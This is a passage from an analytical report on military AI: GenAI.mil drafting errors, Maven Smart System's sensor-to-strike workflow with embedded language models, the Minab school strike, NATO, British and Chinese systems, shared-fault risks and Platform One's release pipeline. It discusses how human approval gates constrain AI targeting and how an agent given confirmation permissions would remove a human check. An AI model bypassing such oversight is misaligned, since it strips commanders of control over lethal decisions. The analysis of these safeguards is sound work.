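A platform used mostly for reading and drafting can still have a large effect when half a million people use it nearly every day. If each asked ten questions a day, and one answer in a thousand contained an error that the user missed, 5,000 errors a day would enter military paperwork. A model that misinterprets a regulation is also likely to repeat the same mistake for everyone who asks about it, whereas human mistakes differ from office to office.

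In May, CDAO started the GenAI.mil Task Force, a 180-day pilot that places technical experts inside operational units (Collins, 2026, *Pentagon Establishes Task Force to Accelerate GenAI.mil Adoption*). The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps was among the first units whose work the task force was streamlining (Collins, 2026, *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon's AI Transformation*).

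A corps headquarters directs several divisions through operations orders, long documents that set out the mission, the timetable, and arrangements for supply and communications. If a planner uploads logistics reports and asks GenAI.mil to draft the supply section, the model could put a fuel delivery on the wrong day. Staff would then copy the date into the division, brigade, and battalion orders, so the error would spread even though the model had no write access to any of them. A battalion officer who doubted the date would find the same one in every order above.

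Brigades already draft orders this way, though possibly with other tools. During an exercise at a training center in Louisiana, officers of a brigade in the 101st Airborne Division, which belongs to the corps, talked through their plan for twenty minutes while software transcribed them. Three of the officers wrote for the Modern War Institute that an AI tool turned the transcript into a first draft of the order thirty minutes later. An officer named Bell, whose unit trained at the same center in April, told Breaking Defense (2026) that AI let his staff send out a brigade warning order less than half an hour after hearing from division, but that he did not find it helpful for devising courses of action.

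Producing orders faster gives soldiers more time to prepare. Bell's staff used the time they saved for war-gaming, which could expose a flaw in the plan but is less likely to catch a wrong date in a supply table unless somebody checks the original reports.

GenAI.mil's lack of classified access limits this danger for now, since orders for real operations are usually classified. OpenAI and Pentagon officials also told Nextgov/FCW that they do not want OpenAI's models used for combat. But CDAO announced that the task force would bring AI into live mission workflows and support battlefield decisions. Keeping GenAI.mil to office work will be harder if it reaches the Secret network, where staff write those orders.

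Reports and contracts can contain errors in the same way. Michael described loading papers into GenAI.mil to draft an annual report to Congress in five hours instead of 200, and Google says teams have used Gemini for first drafts of purchasing documents. Olness imagines an agent that would check a contractor's proposal against a technical standard and look up how often the company's parts had failed. He warns that a model may blame a standard for failures that a supplier caused, and a company could lose a contract because of that mistake.

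The main safeguard is human review. The platform reminds users to check what it produces, and Pentagon officials describe the output of agents as drafts. But training has lagged behind use. In June, when 1.5 million people had used the platform, Michael said 50,000 had signed up for training and there was a waiting list. Olness says all users must complete basic training, so Michael may have meant a longer course. Michael also compared the rules for GenAI.mil to those for a web browser. The comparison works for what staff may look up, but unlike a browser, GenAI.mil also writes reports.

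GenAI.mil received roughly 40 million prompts and four million uploaded documents in its first three months, according to Particle.news' *Google Rolls Out Gemini AI Agents Across Pentagon Workforce*. An intruder who reached that material could learn what much of the unclassified workforce was working on. If the Pentagon discovered that a model had been giving bad answers for a month, the same records would show who had asked but not where people had pasted the answers, so errors that got past review would be hard to trace.

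## Maven Smart System

Maven Smart System puts the model's answer, the battlefield map and the button that orders a strike in the same program. On GenAI.mil, by contrast, a model's mistake can affect an operation only if someone copies it into an order.

Maven Smart System grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to search drone footage for vehicles, buildings and people with AI. Google supplied the early algorithms until its employees protested. According to Lawfare, the Maven team kept using them after Google's contract ended in 2019 and had another company maintain them, but Apple bought that company in early 2020 and stopped the work. Units at first viewed Maven's results in whatever software they already used for drone video. Palantir then built a platform to display the results, which became Maven Smart System. The wider program, also called Maven, includes the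 image-recognition models, and Maven Smart System is the software in which people use the models' results.

### From sensor to strike

Cameron Stanley, the head of CDAO, demonstrated Maven in March 2026. Much of what the public knows about how the system would handle a truck carrying a missile launcher parked beside a warehouse comes from that demonstration. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) describes the demonstration, which a former senior defense official dismissed as an "extended Palantir commercial".

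Maven automatically gathers data from sources including drone video, satellite images, radar and intercepted signals, and shows it on one map. At Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, it drew on 179 data sources in 2024, and industry sources told CSIS that the number has since grown considerably. No human staff could look at all of this data. In 2022, the technology chief of Maxar, a satellite company, said one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images.

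Computer-vision models, which learn to recognize objects in pictures, then scan the images and draw a yellow box around the truck. The map outlines friendly forces and protected places such as schools and hospitals in blue. At this stage the software only makes recommendations.

A person looks at the box and decides whether it contains a launcher. In Stanley's demonstration this took a few clicks, after which the detection moved into a workflow, a sequence of screens for taking a target from discovery to decision. The software carries out the person's decision by changing a record that other users can see.

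Maven then proposes a ranking of the weapons that could hit the truck, based on factors such as distance, fuel and time to strike. In the demonstration, it recommended a .50-caliber machine gun on a Stryker armored vehicle, according to Awesome Capital (2026), a blog that reposted a press account. This is also only a recommendation, and the user selects the weapon.

The demonstration went straight from this choice to the strike. In a real unit, someone with the authority has to approve the strike, and Maven passes the request up the chain of command, according to *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. When the user issues the order, the software carries out an action with real-world consequences.

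How the order reaches the weapon is less clear. A Palantir representative gave Janes, a defense publisher, an example in which the company's platform sent a message over Link 16, a military data network, to an aircraft's fire control computer. The pilot only had to confirm the engagement by releasing the missile. The representative was describing what Palantir's platform can do in general, not how US units have set up Maven. If US units do use Maven this way, the last person to check the target may be a pilot who has never seen the images used to identify it.

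Afterwards the user watches the site through the same feeds, and Maven stores the assessment of the damage.

| Step | Software's part | Person's part | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect feeds | Carries out, without approval for each item | Decides which feeds to connect | Published descriptions |
| Mark objects | Advises | Reviews the marks | Official demonstrations |
| Confirm target | Carries out the change to the record | Decides what the object is | Official demonstrations |
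| Rank weapons | Advises | Selects one | Official demonstrations |
| Order strike | Carries out the transmission | Approves and issues the order | Demonstrations and Probasco's study; the direct link to a weapon is an inference from a vendor's example |
| Watch result | Displays and stores | Judges the damage | Published descriptions |

A former senior defense official told DefenseScoop, in *Feinberg's new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as 'the cornerstone' for CJADC2* (2026), that a platform for sharing information is "fundamentally different" from one for command and control. The official thought it would be "a big deal" if the military began targeting directly from Maven instead of using it to find targets and then passing them to people for review. Stanley's demonstration, which went from identifying a target to striking it "all from one system", suggests that Maven can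 already do both. Whether people still review each target properly depends on the approval steps each command builds into its workflow.

### The language models inside Maven

Palantir connects language models to Maven through a layer called the Artificial Intelligence Platform (AIP). CSIS reviewed unpublished Palantir documentation that describes three tools in it:

- Maven Threads lets users upload documents and ask a model about them.
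- Maven Agent Studio provides assistants that have an organization's own information and tools.
- Maven Logic lets people who cannot program build, test and release functions that run on a language model.

An intelligence sergeant might use Logic, for example, to build a function that extracts every vehicle and place name from patrol reports. Colleagues would soon rely on the list without rereading the reports, so one flaw in the function could affect the whole section's work.

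The models can apparently process much more than uploaded files. In a March 2026 blog post, Palantir described feeding detections from another company's AI into Maven, where agents could answer questions about them in ordinary language. It also described an agent that used detections from drone sensors to recommend next steps. Sean Batir, a former Maven technology chief at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), similarly said that a language model can take in thousands of detections, find patterns over time and help analysts interpret what an enemy intends.

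There is less evidence about which actions the models can trigger. In a fictional scenario that Palantir demonstrated in 2023, an analyst asked an assistant about the battlefield, received several possible plans, and used the same window to advance parts of one. The demonstration showed features that Palantir was still planning. Agent Studio's assistants have tools, but the published descriptions don't specify what those tools can do.

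No public evidence shows a language model ordering a strike. In every published account, a person confirms the target, picks the weapon and issues the order. The workflow and permissions, rather than any limit in the model, reserve these steps for people. If an administrator gave an agent the function that confirms a target, a person would no longer have to do that step.

People have less to do in other parts of Maven. Palantir's documentation describes a feature that helps staff decide which intelligence they may share with allies. The feature includes a library of disclosure rules that runs on a language model, and it automatically sends releasable products to partner networks. If the library gave a wrong answer and someone marked a document releasable because of it, the document could leave American control before anyone noticed.

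NGA director Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth said that by June 2026 Maven would start sending commanders "100 percent machine-generated" intelligence that no human had handled. His statement appears in 3DTested's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*, a copy of a Tom's Hardware article. A commander would be the first person to check such a report, though the report would not itself be an order to fire.

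Claude was the first language model in Maven, and the Pentagon has since replaced it, though the timing is disputed. In June 2026 Stanley told a federal court that xAI's Grok had helped US forces fire more than 2,000 munitions at 2,000 targets in the first four days of the Iran war, which began on February 28. His statement, reported in C4ISRNET's *The unlikely role of Operation Epic Fury* (2026), supported a government motion to dismiss a lawsuit over the power plant that supplies xAI's data centers, so he had a reason to stress Grok's importance. He did not explain what Grok had contributed to any of the strikes. Emil Michael, however, has said that the Pentagon had depended on a single AI vendor, and press reports in March named Claude as the model in Maven. Both models may have been running, since xAI had reached an agreement for classified networks in February.

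He said Maven's language models process nearly two billion tokens (word fragments) each day on the Top Secret network, equivalent to up to six million pages. An agent may resend the same documents to the model at each step of a task, so the number of different pages is probably much lower.

### Results in exercises and in the Iran war

The best-known claim about Maven is that about 20 people using it matched the performance of a highly regarded targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000 staff. Probasco reported this result from Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises in which the XVIII Airborne Corps practiced finding and prioritizing targets and assigning them to firing units. The exercises began with simulations and ended with live rounds fired at practice targets.

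Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors involved in building the system, and watched one development exercise in June 2023. The report doesn't give the number of targets, the time each took or the error rate, partly because Maven was in operational use and the details were sensitive. It also doesn't say whether the two cells did the same jobs. And practice targets cannot shoot back or jam a sensor. The comparison is good evidence that Maven saves a great deal of labor, but the hundredfold difference in staff is too precise an estimate of the savings.

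Joe O'Callaghan, the retired colonel who led Maven's development at the corps, has given a lower estimate. Hvylya's *Palantir's Maven System Plans Iraq-Scale Operations With a Fraction of the Staff*, which drew on The Economist, reports that he described a classified study on a podcast. In the study, planners using Maven needed a tenth of the usual staff for a campaign as large as the Iraq war. Planning a whole war and finding urgent targets are different tasks, so both figures could be right.

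In the Iran war, Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. CSIS calls this ten times what was possible before Maven, but doesn't give the earlier figures. Later totals suggest that the first day was exceptional. US forces struck 2,000 targets in the first four days, which leaves about 330 a day for the next three. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports Stanley's total of 13,000 in 38 days, or about 320 a day after the first. Militaries normally prepare the opening targets of a campaign long in advance, so the first day's total probably reflects months of planning and the number of missiles and aircraft in place as much as the speed of the software. All of these figures count strikes and don't show how many hit what the planners believed was there.

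An anonymous NGA official told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. CSIS repeats the claim, but without data on accuracy it is hard to judge how useful the extra speed is.

The published accuracy figures are older and less favorable. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data from a 2024 Bloomberg report in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Maven's rate fell below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility. If 60 percent is the share of labels that are correct, a person checking 1,000 labels would have to catch about 400 errors. Developers have updated the models since then. As an example of how they do this, Probasco describes soldiers who noticed that changing weather had made an algorithm worse and worked with the developers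 to improve it.

### Human checks and the Minab school

Army leaders told Probasco's team that they hoped firing units could eventually make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour, each to choose or dismiss a target. If a cell of 20 people divided the work evenly, each person would have 72 seconds per decision. Many dismissals would take less time, leaving more for hard cases. But 72 seconds is hardly enough to find out whether a building's use has changed since the last report, and critics of AI targeting soon had an example of such a change being missed.

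On February 28, the first day of the war, a US missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the Iranian city of Minab. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that more than 170 people died, most of them students. According to a military investigation's preliminary findings, reported by The New York Times (2026), Central Command officers had created the target coordinates from outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency, and the building had once been part of the military base next door. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued that the use of old intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions, and called for reform and accountability.

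*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, published by Semafor, cites sources who blamed people for the strike. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, but reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared new images with old ones. Another former official rejected the idea that AI was running the war. Stanley argued for automation because people who watch screens for 16 hours a day "get tired" and "miss things". The Pentagon said in March that it was still investigating the strike.

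The evidence so far points to an old record, not a false detection by a vision model. But the record still had to pass through the people and software that turn information into targets. In July, The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) summarized a CNN report in which three sources said that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts about out-of-date intelligence. The sources said officials had repeatedly ignored these warnings for "expediency" and that this contributed directly to the strike.

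The summary doesn't identify the platform as Maven. Whichever system it was, people in a hurry overrode its good advice, which makes "humans are to blame" a weaker defense of fast targeting than it may seem. One remedy is to let the software flag old intelligence and hold the target in the workflow until somebody checks a recent image. This would slow targeting somewhat, and commanders would need a way to override the hold in an emergency, but the system would record who made each override and when.

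Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg promised in a March memorandum that formal status for Maven would bring "rigorous testing and evaluation standards" and clear accountability. Pentagon spokespeople declined to discuss the transition, citing operational security. Meanwhile, the staff for testing and accountability has shrunk. Hegseth cut the operational test office and closed the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, according to a Brennan Center report that 3DTested cites.

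### Users, money and formal status

Palantir's original Maven contract, from May 2024, was worth up to $480 million over five years and initially covered five combatant commands. A year later the Pentagon raised the ceiling by $795 million, to nearly $1.3 billion through 2029. DefenseScoop's *'Growing demand' sparks DOD to raise Palantir's Maven contract* reported more than 20,000 active users at that point, across three security domains. By January 2026 there were about 50,000, and in September Mazol said the number had passed 100,000, according to Harper.

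Manson (2026) reported in *Pentagon to push AI battlefield integration with focus on Maven* that every combatant command was using Maven by March 2026. The Marine Corps extended it to all its commands in October. Terrill (2026) reported in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* that the Corps' earlier license had covered only selected units on SIPRNet, while the new one covers any network on which a Marine has authorized access. NATO has its own version of Maven.

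The Army's standard Maven operator course lasts eight hours, according to the U.S. Army's *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system*. That may be enough to learn the interface, but it leaves little time to learn when Maven's detections are likely to be wrong.

Feinberg's March 9 memorandum ordered the Pentagon to make Maven Smart System a program of record, an approved acquisition program with its own budget line, by the end of September. The Army would handle the contracts, and oversight would move from the NGA to the CDAO. Virginia Burger of the Project on Government Oversight called this "as permanent a position as a program can get". Probasco thought the deadline was aggressive and worried that more structure could stifle a system that had grown quickly because it had so little.

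It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline. By early August it had appointed an Army colonel, Molly Solsbury, as program director, but the department was still evaluating "programmatic options" for command and control, an official told DefenseScoop (*Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director*, 2026). On September 22, eight days before the deadline, Harper still described the change as something Feinberg had directed.

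The fiscal 2027 budget request includes more than $1.5 billion to widen access to Maven, which is more than the whole Palantir contract allows through 2029. CSIS puts the figure at $2.3 billion, which also covers the Joint Fires Network, a related battle management platform. Congress has to approve the money. Feinberg moved Maven's contracts to an Army agreement with Palantir, which opened a new purchasing route. That agreement could be worth up to $10 billion, according to GovConWire's *Pentagon to Designate Palantir Maven AI as Program of Record*.

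The Pentagon wants Maven to anchor a larger project, Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2), which aims to link sensors, weapons and commanders across the services and with allies. According to CSIS, the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, found in April 2025 that the Pentagon had no framework to guide the project and had not set concrete goals or tracked progress toward them. It also found that the services were duplicating each other's efforts, data rules were restrictive, and few people knew the lessons of earlier experiments. Maven might reduce the duplication, since it is a working product that all the services use, but its popularity could also make the lack of a plan harder to notice. In August, the Pentagon would not tell DefenseScoop whether every combatant command could reach the latest tools through Maven.

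### One system in place of eight or nine

Stanley's main argument for Maven is that it replaced "eight or nine systems" and the work of moving detections between them by hand. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports that he put the number at "six, eight, ten" in September. Some analysts had compared printouts from terminals in different places. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who founded Project Maven, said analysts spent 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analyzing it.

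The eight separate systems used before Maven had an accidental security benefit. An intruder who took over one of them could see or falsify only the data it held, and an officer copying a location from one screen to another might notice that the two disagreed. Maven puts the feeds, the target records, the positions of friendly forces and the channel for orders in one place, so someone who controlled the platform could change both a target's coordinates and the map a user would check them against.

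Joining systems also has security advantages. Defenders have one product to patch and one set of logs to watch, instead of several older systems that are often badly maintained. Maven can limit what each user sees by role and clearance, so a stolen password should expose only what that user could see. Running copies on separate classified networks makes it harder for an intruder to move between them. These protections work well against a thief with one account but are much weaker against someone who controls the platform's administration or its software updates, because the same update can reach every network.

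The loss of independent checks is harder to repair. In 2026 the Marine Corps replaced its manual process for situation reports, in which units tell headquarters where they are and what is happening, with an application inside Maven. This saves work, but reports that could contradict Maven's map now reach commanders through Maven itself. If the platform failed or gave false information, staff would need another way to contact units, and some of them would have to remember how to use it. The sensors would still work, but within a few years staff could lose much of their skill in combining the data by hand.

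Responsibility for security has also become more concentrated. Under Feinberg's memorandum, the research and engineering office, which Michael heads, replaces the NGA as authorizing official for Maven and its cloud, which makes it responsible for accepting the security risk. CDAO, which runs the Maven program, belongs to the same part of the Pentagon. The memorandum also lets the office adjust the timeline for any task that would hurt delivery to the troops. A single accountable office can speed up repairs, but the officials who most want Maven to spread now also decide whether it is secure enough. A former senior defense official told DefenseScoop that the rush had probably left "a lot of flaws" in Maven's security, and questioned how the Pentagon could be sure the system was secure.

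It is also unclear how much of Maven the government could run without Palantir. Terrill describes the platform as government-owned, while Stanley called it "Palantir's software-as-a-service product". The government probably owns the program and its data, and Palantir owns the underlying software. The Pentagon can change the language model in Maven, as it has done with Claude, far more easily than it can replace Palantir. The former official who backed Feinberg's plans warned that making Maven the military's main command platform "would lock them in for a decade".

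## Command systems in allied and Chinese forces

Palantir also sells Maven to US allies, so several armed forces now depend on one company's software. NATO bought its own version in 2025, and Britain has a separate agreement with Palantir. China's military has asked suppliers for command and training systems that run Chinese models such as DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen. NATO and British officials discuss their systems in public, at least in outline, while most of the public evidence on China comes from purchase notices and research papers.

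### NATO's version of Maven

On March 25, 2025, NATO's technology agency, NCIA, finished buying Maven Smart System NATO for Allied Command Operations, which runs the alliance's military operations. The purchase took six months from the first list of requirements, according to NCIA's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025). The software includes language models and supports targeting, planning and combining intelligence from different sources. NATO did not disclose the price, according to Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir’s Maven AI for military planning amid trans-Atlantic tension* (2025).

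Palantir's Maven Smart System spread from NATO's military headquarters in Belgium to other commands. Rozouvan (2026) reported in *NATO's JFC Norfolk to receive Palantir's Maven Smart System* that the joint command at Brunssum in the Netherlands had it by March 2026 and that the one in Norfolk, Virginia, expected it by the end of May. NATO plans to put it in all its operational headquarters. The Joint Warfare Centre (2025) in Norway, which directs NATO's largest exercises, has trained staff to use it there.

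NATO declared in June 2026 that its Palantir AI system had reached "full technical operational capability". Three months earlier, Vice Admiral James Morley, the deputy commander at Norfolk, had told Rozouvan that "we are at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us". Both statements may be accurate, because software can work as designed long before its users know when to trust it. In July The Times reported that the alliance was using the system to track Russian troops, according to the Ukrainian outlet 24 Kanal's *НАТО розгорнуло систему штучного інтелекту Palantir для відстеження військ Росії* (2026).

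NCIA's announcement did not cover where the servers are, which language models the system uses, or whether it exchanges data with the American Maven. DefenseScoop called NATO's system "a version of" the US one, so the two probably share much of their code. Some data probably also passes between them, since the American Maven can automatically send releasable intelligence to partner networks, and British contract notices describe Palantir systems that work with those of NATO and other allies. This does not mean that American officers can open NATO's files or that NATO officers can open American ones.

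### Europe's worry about a kill switch

In October 2026 Ukraine reported restrictions on its use of Starshield, SpaceX's satellite service for military customers. Terminals stopped working on fast-moving platforms, which made it harder to use interceptor drones against Russian attacks. US officials, Ukrainian officials and SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, gave conflicting explanations. Ukrainian and European officials suspected a political motive, because President Trump had just demanded that Ukraine stop striking Russian oil refineries.

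Europeans then asked whether Palantir or Washington could do the same to Maven. Louis Mosley, who runs Palantir's business in the UK and Europe, told Reuters that customers have full operational control and that "there are no kill switches" (Gray, 2026, *Palantir says it cannot shut off NATO AI system*).

Mosley's claim is plausible, although he is selling software to worried customers. SpaceX can restrict a satellite connection at any moment because the connection always passes through its equipment, whereas a program on NATO's own computers can keep running without its maker. But his assurance does not cover future updates, and Washington could pressure an ally by forbidding Palantir to supply them.

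The language models may be easier to cut off than the rest of Maven. Anthropic withdrew two models in June 2026. An allied headquarters using either one on the vendor's servers would have lost its assistant, but the map and target records would still have worked.

Germany and France have not adopted Maven for their national forces. In April the head of Germany's cyber command called it "inconceivable" that a private company's employees should have access to the national military database. Mosley replied that customers decide whether Palantir staff help run the system, and that any such staff would be cleared citizens of the country concerned. The option to exclude Palantir staff would address the German objection if Germany could run Maven well without the company's help, which probably depends on how many engineers its military has to spare.

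Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *В НАТО признались, что управляют боевыми операциями с помощью ИИ Palantir* (2026) cites a Politico interview in which Admiral Pierre Vandier, who leads NATO's modernization command, said the alliance had no viable alternative to Palantir's battlefield AI. The newspaper belongs to the Russian state and has a reason to stress Western dependence, but recent purchases are consistent with Vandier's statement. Several European forces use Palantir's Maven, and *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI* (Adamowski, 2026) reports that Poland signed a contract for it in late November. German and French officials announced plans in July for European digital infrastructure under their own control, but these plans do not give commanders a replacement for the software they already use.

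### Britain's agreements with Palantir

Britain has bought from Palantir for years, and the contracts have grown. ITPro's *MoD targets ‘integrated’ data-driven armed forces with £75m Palantir deal* covered an earlier agreement worth £75 million. In December 2025, the UK Ministry of Defence announced a £240.6 million contract, more than three times as large, in *UK5* (2025), a notice it must publish before awarding a contract without competition. TechRadar's *Palantir to continue UK Ministry of Defense work in new three-year deal* reported that the contract runs for three years and that the ministry used a defense and security exemption to award it directly.

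The UK Ministry of Defence's notice *MOD Palantir Enterprise Agreement* (2026) describes the purchase as "licencing and support" for data analysis. The software supports decisions from strategy to live operations, at several levels of classification. The ministry is therefore paying to use software that Palantir presumably still owns. The notice does not name Maven.

The contract may well keep all the data on British servers under British control, but the public cannot check because the ministry never published it. British law gives departments 90 days to publish a contract or state publicly that they are withholding it for security or commercial reasons. According to *MoD failed to publish £240m Palantir contract* (Amin, 2026), the ministry did neither and offered a redacted copy on request, which the law does not allow as a substitute. It blamed an "admin error".

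Palantir has also led a closed review of how the ministry buys software, which Amin and Geoghegan (2026) described in *Revealed* using documents released under freedom of information law. Mosley presented the review to a defense minister in February 2026. It recommended less paperwork, lighter scrutiny of new deals, and expanding existing contracts without new competitions. The ministry rejected only one of the 35 recommendations outright. Some of this advice may be good, and the Pentagon has cut its own paperwork for similar reasons. But expanding contracts without competition favors companies that already hold large ones.

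Members of Parliament have objected to the public sector's dependence on a few American suppliers. In June 2026 the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *MPs warn that Palantir's increasing presence in the UK public sector* (2026) called the company's growing role an "unacceptable point of weakness". The committee was also worried about Microsoft and Amazon, and argued that this dependence could leave public services "at the mercy" of foreign actors. It said other companies could supply the same kind of connecting software, and urged the government to use a 2027 break clause to end Palantir's contract with the National Health Service.

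The committee was writing about the whole public sector and Vandier about battlefield software, so they don't necessarily disagree about the alternatives. A hospital data platform has more potential suppliers than a targeting system, and a health service can plan a change over several years without an enemy exploiting the disruption. The UK government has answered part of the concern in its plans for the Digital Targeting Web, a network meant to link British sensors, commanders and weapons. In *New strategic partnership to unlock billions and boost military AI and innovation*, published in September 2025, it promises that the network will have many suppliers. It also estimates that Palantir could win up to £750 million of British defense work over five years. With that much work, Palantir could still become the one supplier that the others have to connect to.

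### Chinese purchase notices

China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) publishes some of its purchase requests online. Two US House committees collected several that name commercial AI models, and *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (IANS, 2026) describes the requests.

| Date | What the notice sought | Models named |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Models for an office network, which the military could adapt locally | Zhipu's GLM |
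| January 2026 | Servers for an "intelligent command information system" | Qwen and DeepSeek |
| May 2026 | Comments on a project to develop software and agents on a network without internet access | DeepSeek, Qwen, Moonshot's Kimi and MiniMax |
| July 2, 2026 | Help with medical records and clinical decisions | DeepSeek or Qwen |
| July 10, 2026 | A cyber training range that supports "intelligent attack" | DeepSeek |

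These models suit isolated military networks because their developers publish the weights. The January notice comes closest to Maven, but it requests servers that can run a model and gives little indication of what the model would do for a commander.

In October 2025 Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, counted dozens of such notices from the previous six months seeking DeepSeek-based tools. They also found that some PLA experts want DeepSeek used throughout the chain from sensors to commanders, while debate continues inside the military about its usefulness. Reuters, in a story carried by BusinessWorld, found a dozen tenders that indicated DeepSeek use but could not verify all the documents Cheung and Lau had seen. By April 2026 the Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*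 had added models from Alibaba and iFlytek to the list.

A purchase request shows that some part of the PLA wanted a product, and a contract award shows that it chose a supplier, but neither shows that the supplier delivered, that the tool worked or that any unit uses it. The House committees did not identify a live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List*, a February 2026 study of PLA purchase requests, recommends continued monitoring to catch the first signs of deployment. Recorded Future's *Artificial Eyes* concluded in June 2025 that the PLA had "likely procured" generative AI for intelligence work.

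The procurement notices could also understate what the PLA has. It probably buys its most sensitive systems out of public view, so the lack of a notice for a Chinese equivalent of Maven is weak evidence that none exists. Most people who study the notices are American, and some argue for tighter export controls or bans on Chinese models. But they quote the PLA's own documents, and Reuters separately confirmed some of the pattern.

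### Research with American models

Chinese military researchers have also used American models. Reuters reviewed more than 80 papers and patents for AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026). Many describe distillation, which means training a smaller model on a stronger model's answers. Researchers in PLA Unit 96941, which works on military intelligence and cyber warfare, had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarize software code. They then used the summaries to train a Chinese model that could run entirely inside military networks.

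OpenAI never published GPT-3.5's weights, so the researchers must have sent the code they wanted summarized to an outside service. They considered such services unsuitable for classified material and may have sent only harmless samples; otherwise, an American company received Chinese military code.

Other papers describe models meant for use in the field. The PLA's National University of Defense Technology shrank an image-processing model so that a drone could analyze live video after losing its connection. The Academy of Military Sciences ran a small target-recognition model on tactical hardware in simulated operations with drones, ships and unmanned submarines. These papers are good evidence of technical skill, but a simulation covers only the conditions, such as bad weather, that its designers included, and neither paper shows that the PLA has issued the model it describes to its forces.

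### Whether a fault would stay in one country

| System | What could carry a fault across a border | What would probably keep it inside one |
|---|---|---|
| NATO's Maven | Shared Palantir code, and data that allies exchange | Separate copies that each customer controls |
| Britain's Palantir software | The same company's code, and links to allied systems | The ministry's own servers and accounts, if the contract provides for them |
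| Chinese military tools | Published weights that foreign companies also run | Offline copies and many separate suppliers |

If an intruder compromised Maven's developers, a bad update could reach the Pentagon, NATO and Poland. Whether it spread that far would depend on how much code the versions share and how carefully each customer tests updates. Separate copies help because customers can install an update on different days. If NATO installed an update a month after the Pentagon, it would avoid any fault discovered in that month. But it would also run a month longer with known security holes, and a well-hidden fault would still get through.

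Shared data could carry an error between allies even if every copy of the software were sound. If someone altered a missile launcher's location in one country's system, that system could pass the false location to an ally. A British officer might then see the same location on British and American maps and take the match as confirmation, even though both came from one record.

China's arrangements give an intruder at a single company less reach, because an offline copy of DeepSeek has no connection to its developer and the PLA buys AI from many companies. In CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion*, close to three-quarters of 338 organizations that had won AI-related military contracts reported no state ownership. But if most of these organizations build on the same model, such as DeepSeek or Qwen, they share any fault in that model's weights.

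Companies outside China use the same weights. Airbnb told the House committees that it runs customized Qwen models on computers in the United States for customer support. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warns that companies can adapt and rename a model, and that each copy carries the original's training and behavior. Further training can change how a model behaves, so copies do not always behave like the original, but a flaw in rarely used parts of Qwen could plausibly survive in both a PLA command tool and a company's customer support tool. The committees' chairmen want a standard that would let buyers identify the model inside a product.

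Chinese models can also learn faults from American ones. If GPT-3.5 misread a certain kind of code, the model that Unit 96941 trained on GPT-3.5's summaries could have learned the same mistake, without any connection between the two networks. Through those summaries, an intruder at OpenAI could have influenced what the Chinese model learned but could not have controlled it.

Allies can warn one another when a shared fault appears. Polish officers who found a flaw in Maven would have good reason to tell NATO, the Pentagon and Palantir, while a Chinese unit that found one in Qwen would have little reason to tell anyone abroad.

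## AI coding assistants in military software

Military developers now use coding assistants, which apply a language model to source code, for anything from a single line to a whole feature. Unlike a chat model's answer, the code these assistants write keeps running for as long as the program is in use, and other programs may come to depend on it. Whether a mistake in that code reaches the troops depends on the checks it goes through before release.

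### From a developer's change to a released program

Platform One, an Air Force software factory that serves teams across the military, publishes much of its checking process. It has three main products. Iron Bank is a repository of vetted containers, which package a program with what it needs to run. Big Bang is a set of open-source tools for building and running secure software. Party Bus is a hosting service with a ready-made build pipeline, the automated steps that turn source code into a released program.

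Suppose a team on Party Bus maintains an application that works out when each helicopter is due for inspection. The Air Force has cut the interval for one rotor part from 150 flight hours to 125, and a developer has to change the program. Platform One's *Pipeline Basics* and Platform One's *GitLab Policy Finding Approvals* describe the route:

1. The developer edits a separate copy of the code, called a branch, and ideally tests it on their own computer first.
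2. The developer opens a merge request, a proposal to add the change to the main version. Since September 2025 nobody may change the main version directly. Scanners search the new code for known kinds of security flaw, and any new one rated medium or worse blocks the merge until the developer fixes it or Platform One's security staff grant an exception.
3. The pipeline gathers the outside code libraries that the program uses and runs the team's unit tests, which each check a small piece of the program. Together these tests must exercise at least 80 percent of the team's code. Other jobs look for malware, for passwords left in the code, and for libraries with published flaws.
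4. The pipeline packs the program into a container. It must build on an approved container, and it may not download anything from the internet at this stage.
5. The pipeline installs the container in staging, a rehearsal environment, where it runs the team's tests of the whole application and an automated attack.
6. A team member starts the release by hand, and the pipeline then installs the new version for users automatically.

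A team using Platform One cannot release software until it has a Certificate to Field, which removes the need to seek its own authority to operate. Platform One's *Certificate to Field Technical Execution Guide* requires a security plan, a diagram of every connection, and scan results that are either clean or explained. Security staff log in and try the application before the team meets the chief information security officer. The certificate covers one major version, so later minor releases rely on the automated checks and the team's judgment. The team decides whether a release is major or minor.

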